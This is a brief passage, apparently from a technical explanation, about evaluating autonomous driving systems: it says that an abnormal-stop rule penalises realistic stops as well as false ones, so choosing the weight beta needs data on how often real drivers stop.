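The rules supply some of the information that the log lacks, but they don't describe how often real drivers do the things the rules cover. The abnormal-stop rule treats every stop without an approved reason as a failure, so an evaluator that followed it perfectly would discourage both false stops and realistic ones, such as a driver stopping to look for an address. To choose the right value of $\beta$, developers would need to know how often real drivers stop when nothing is in their way.
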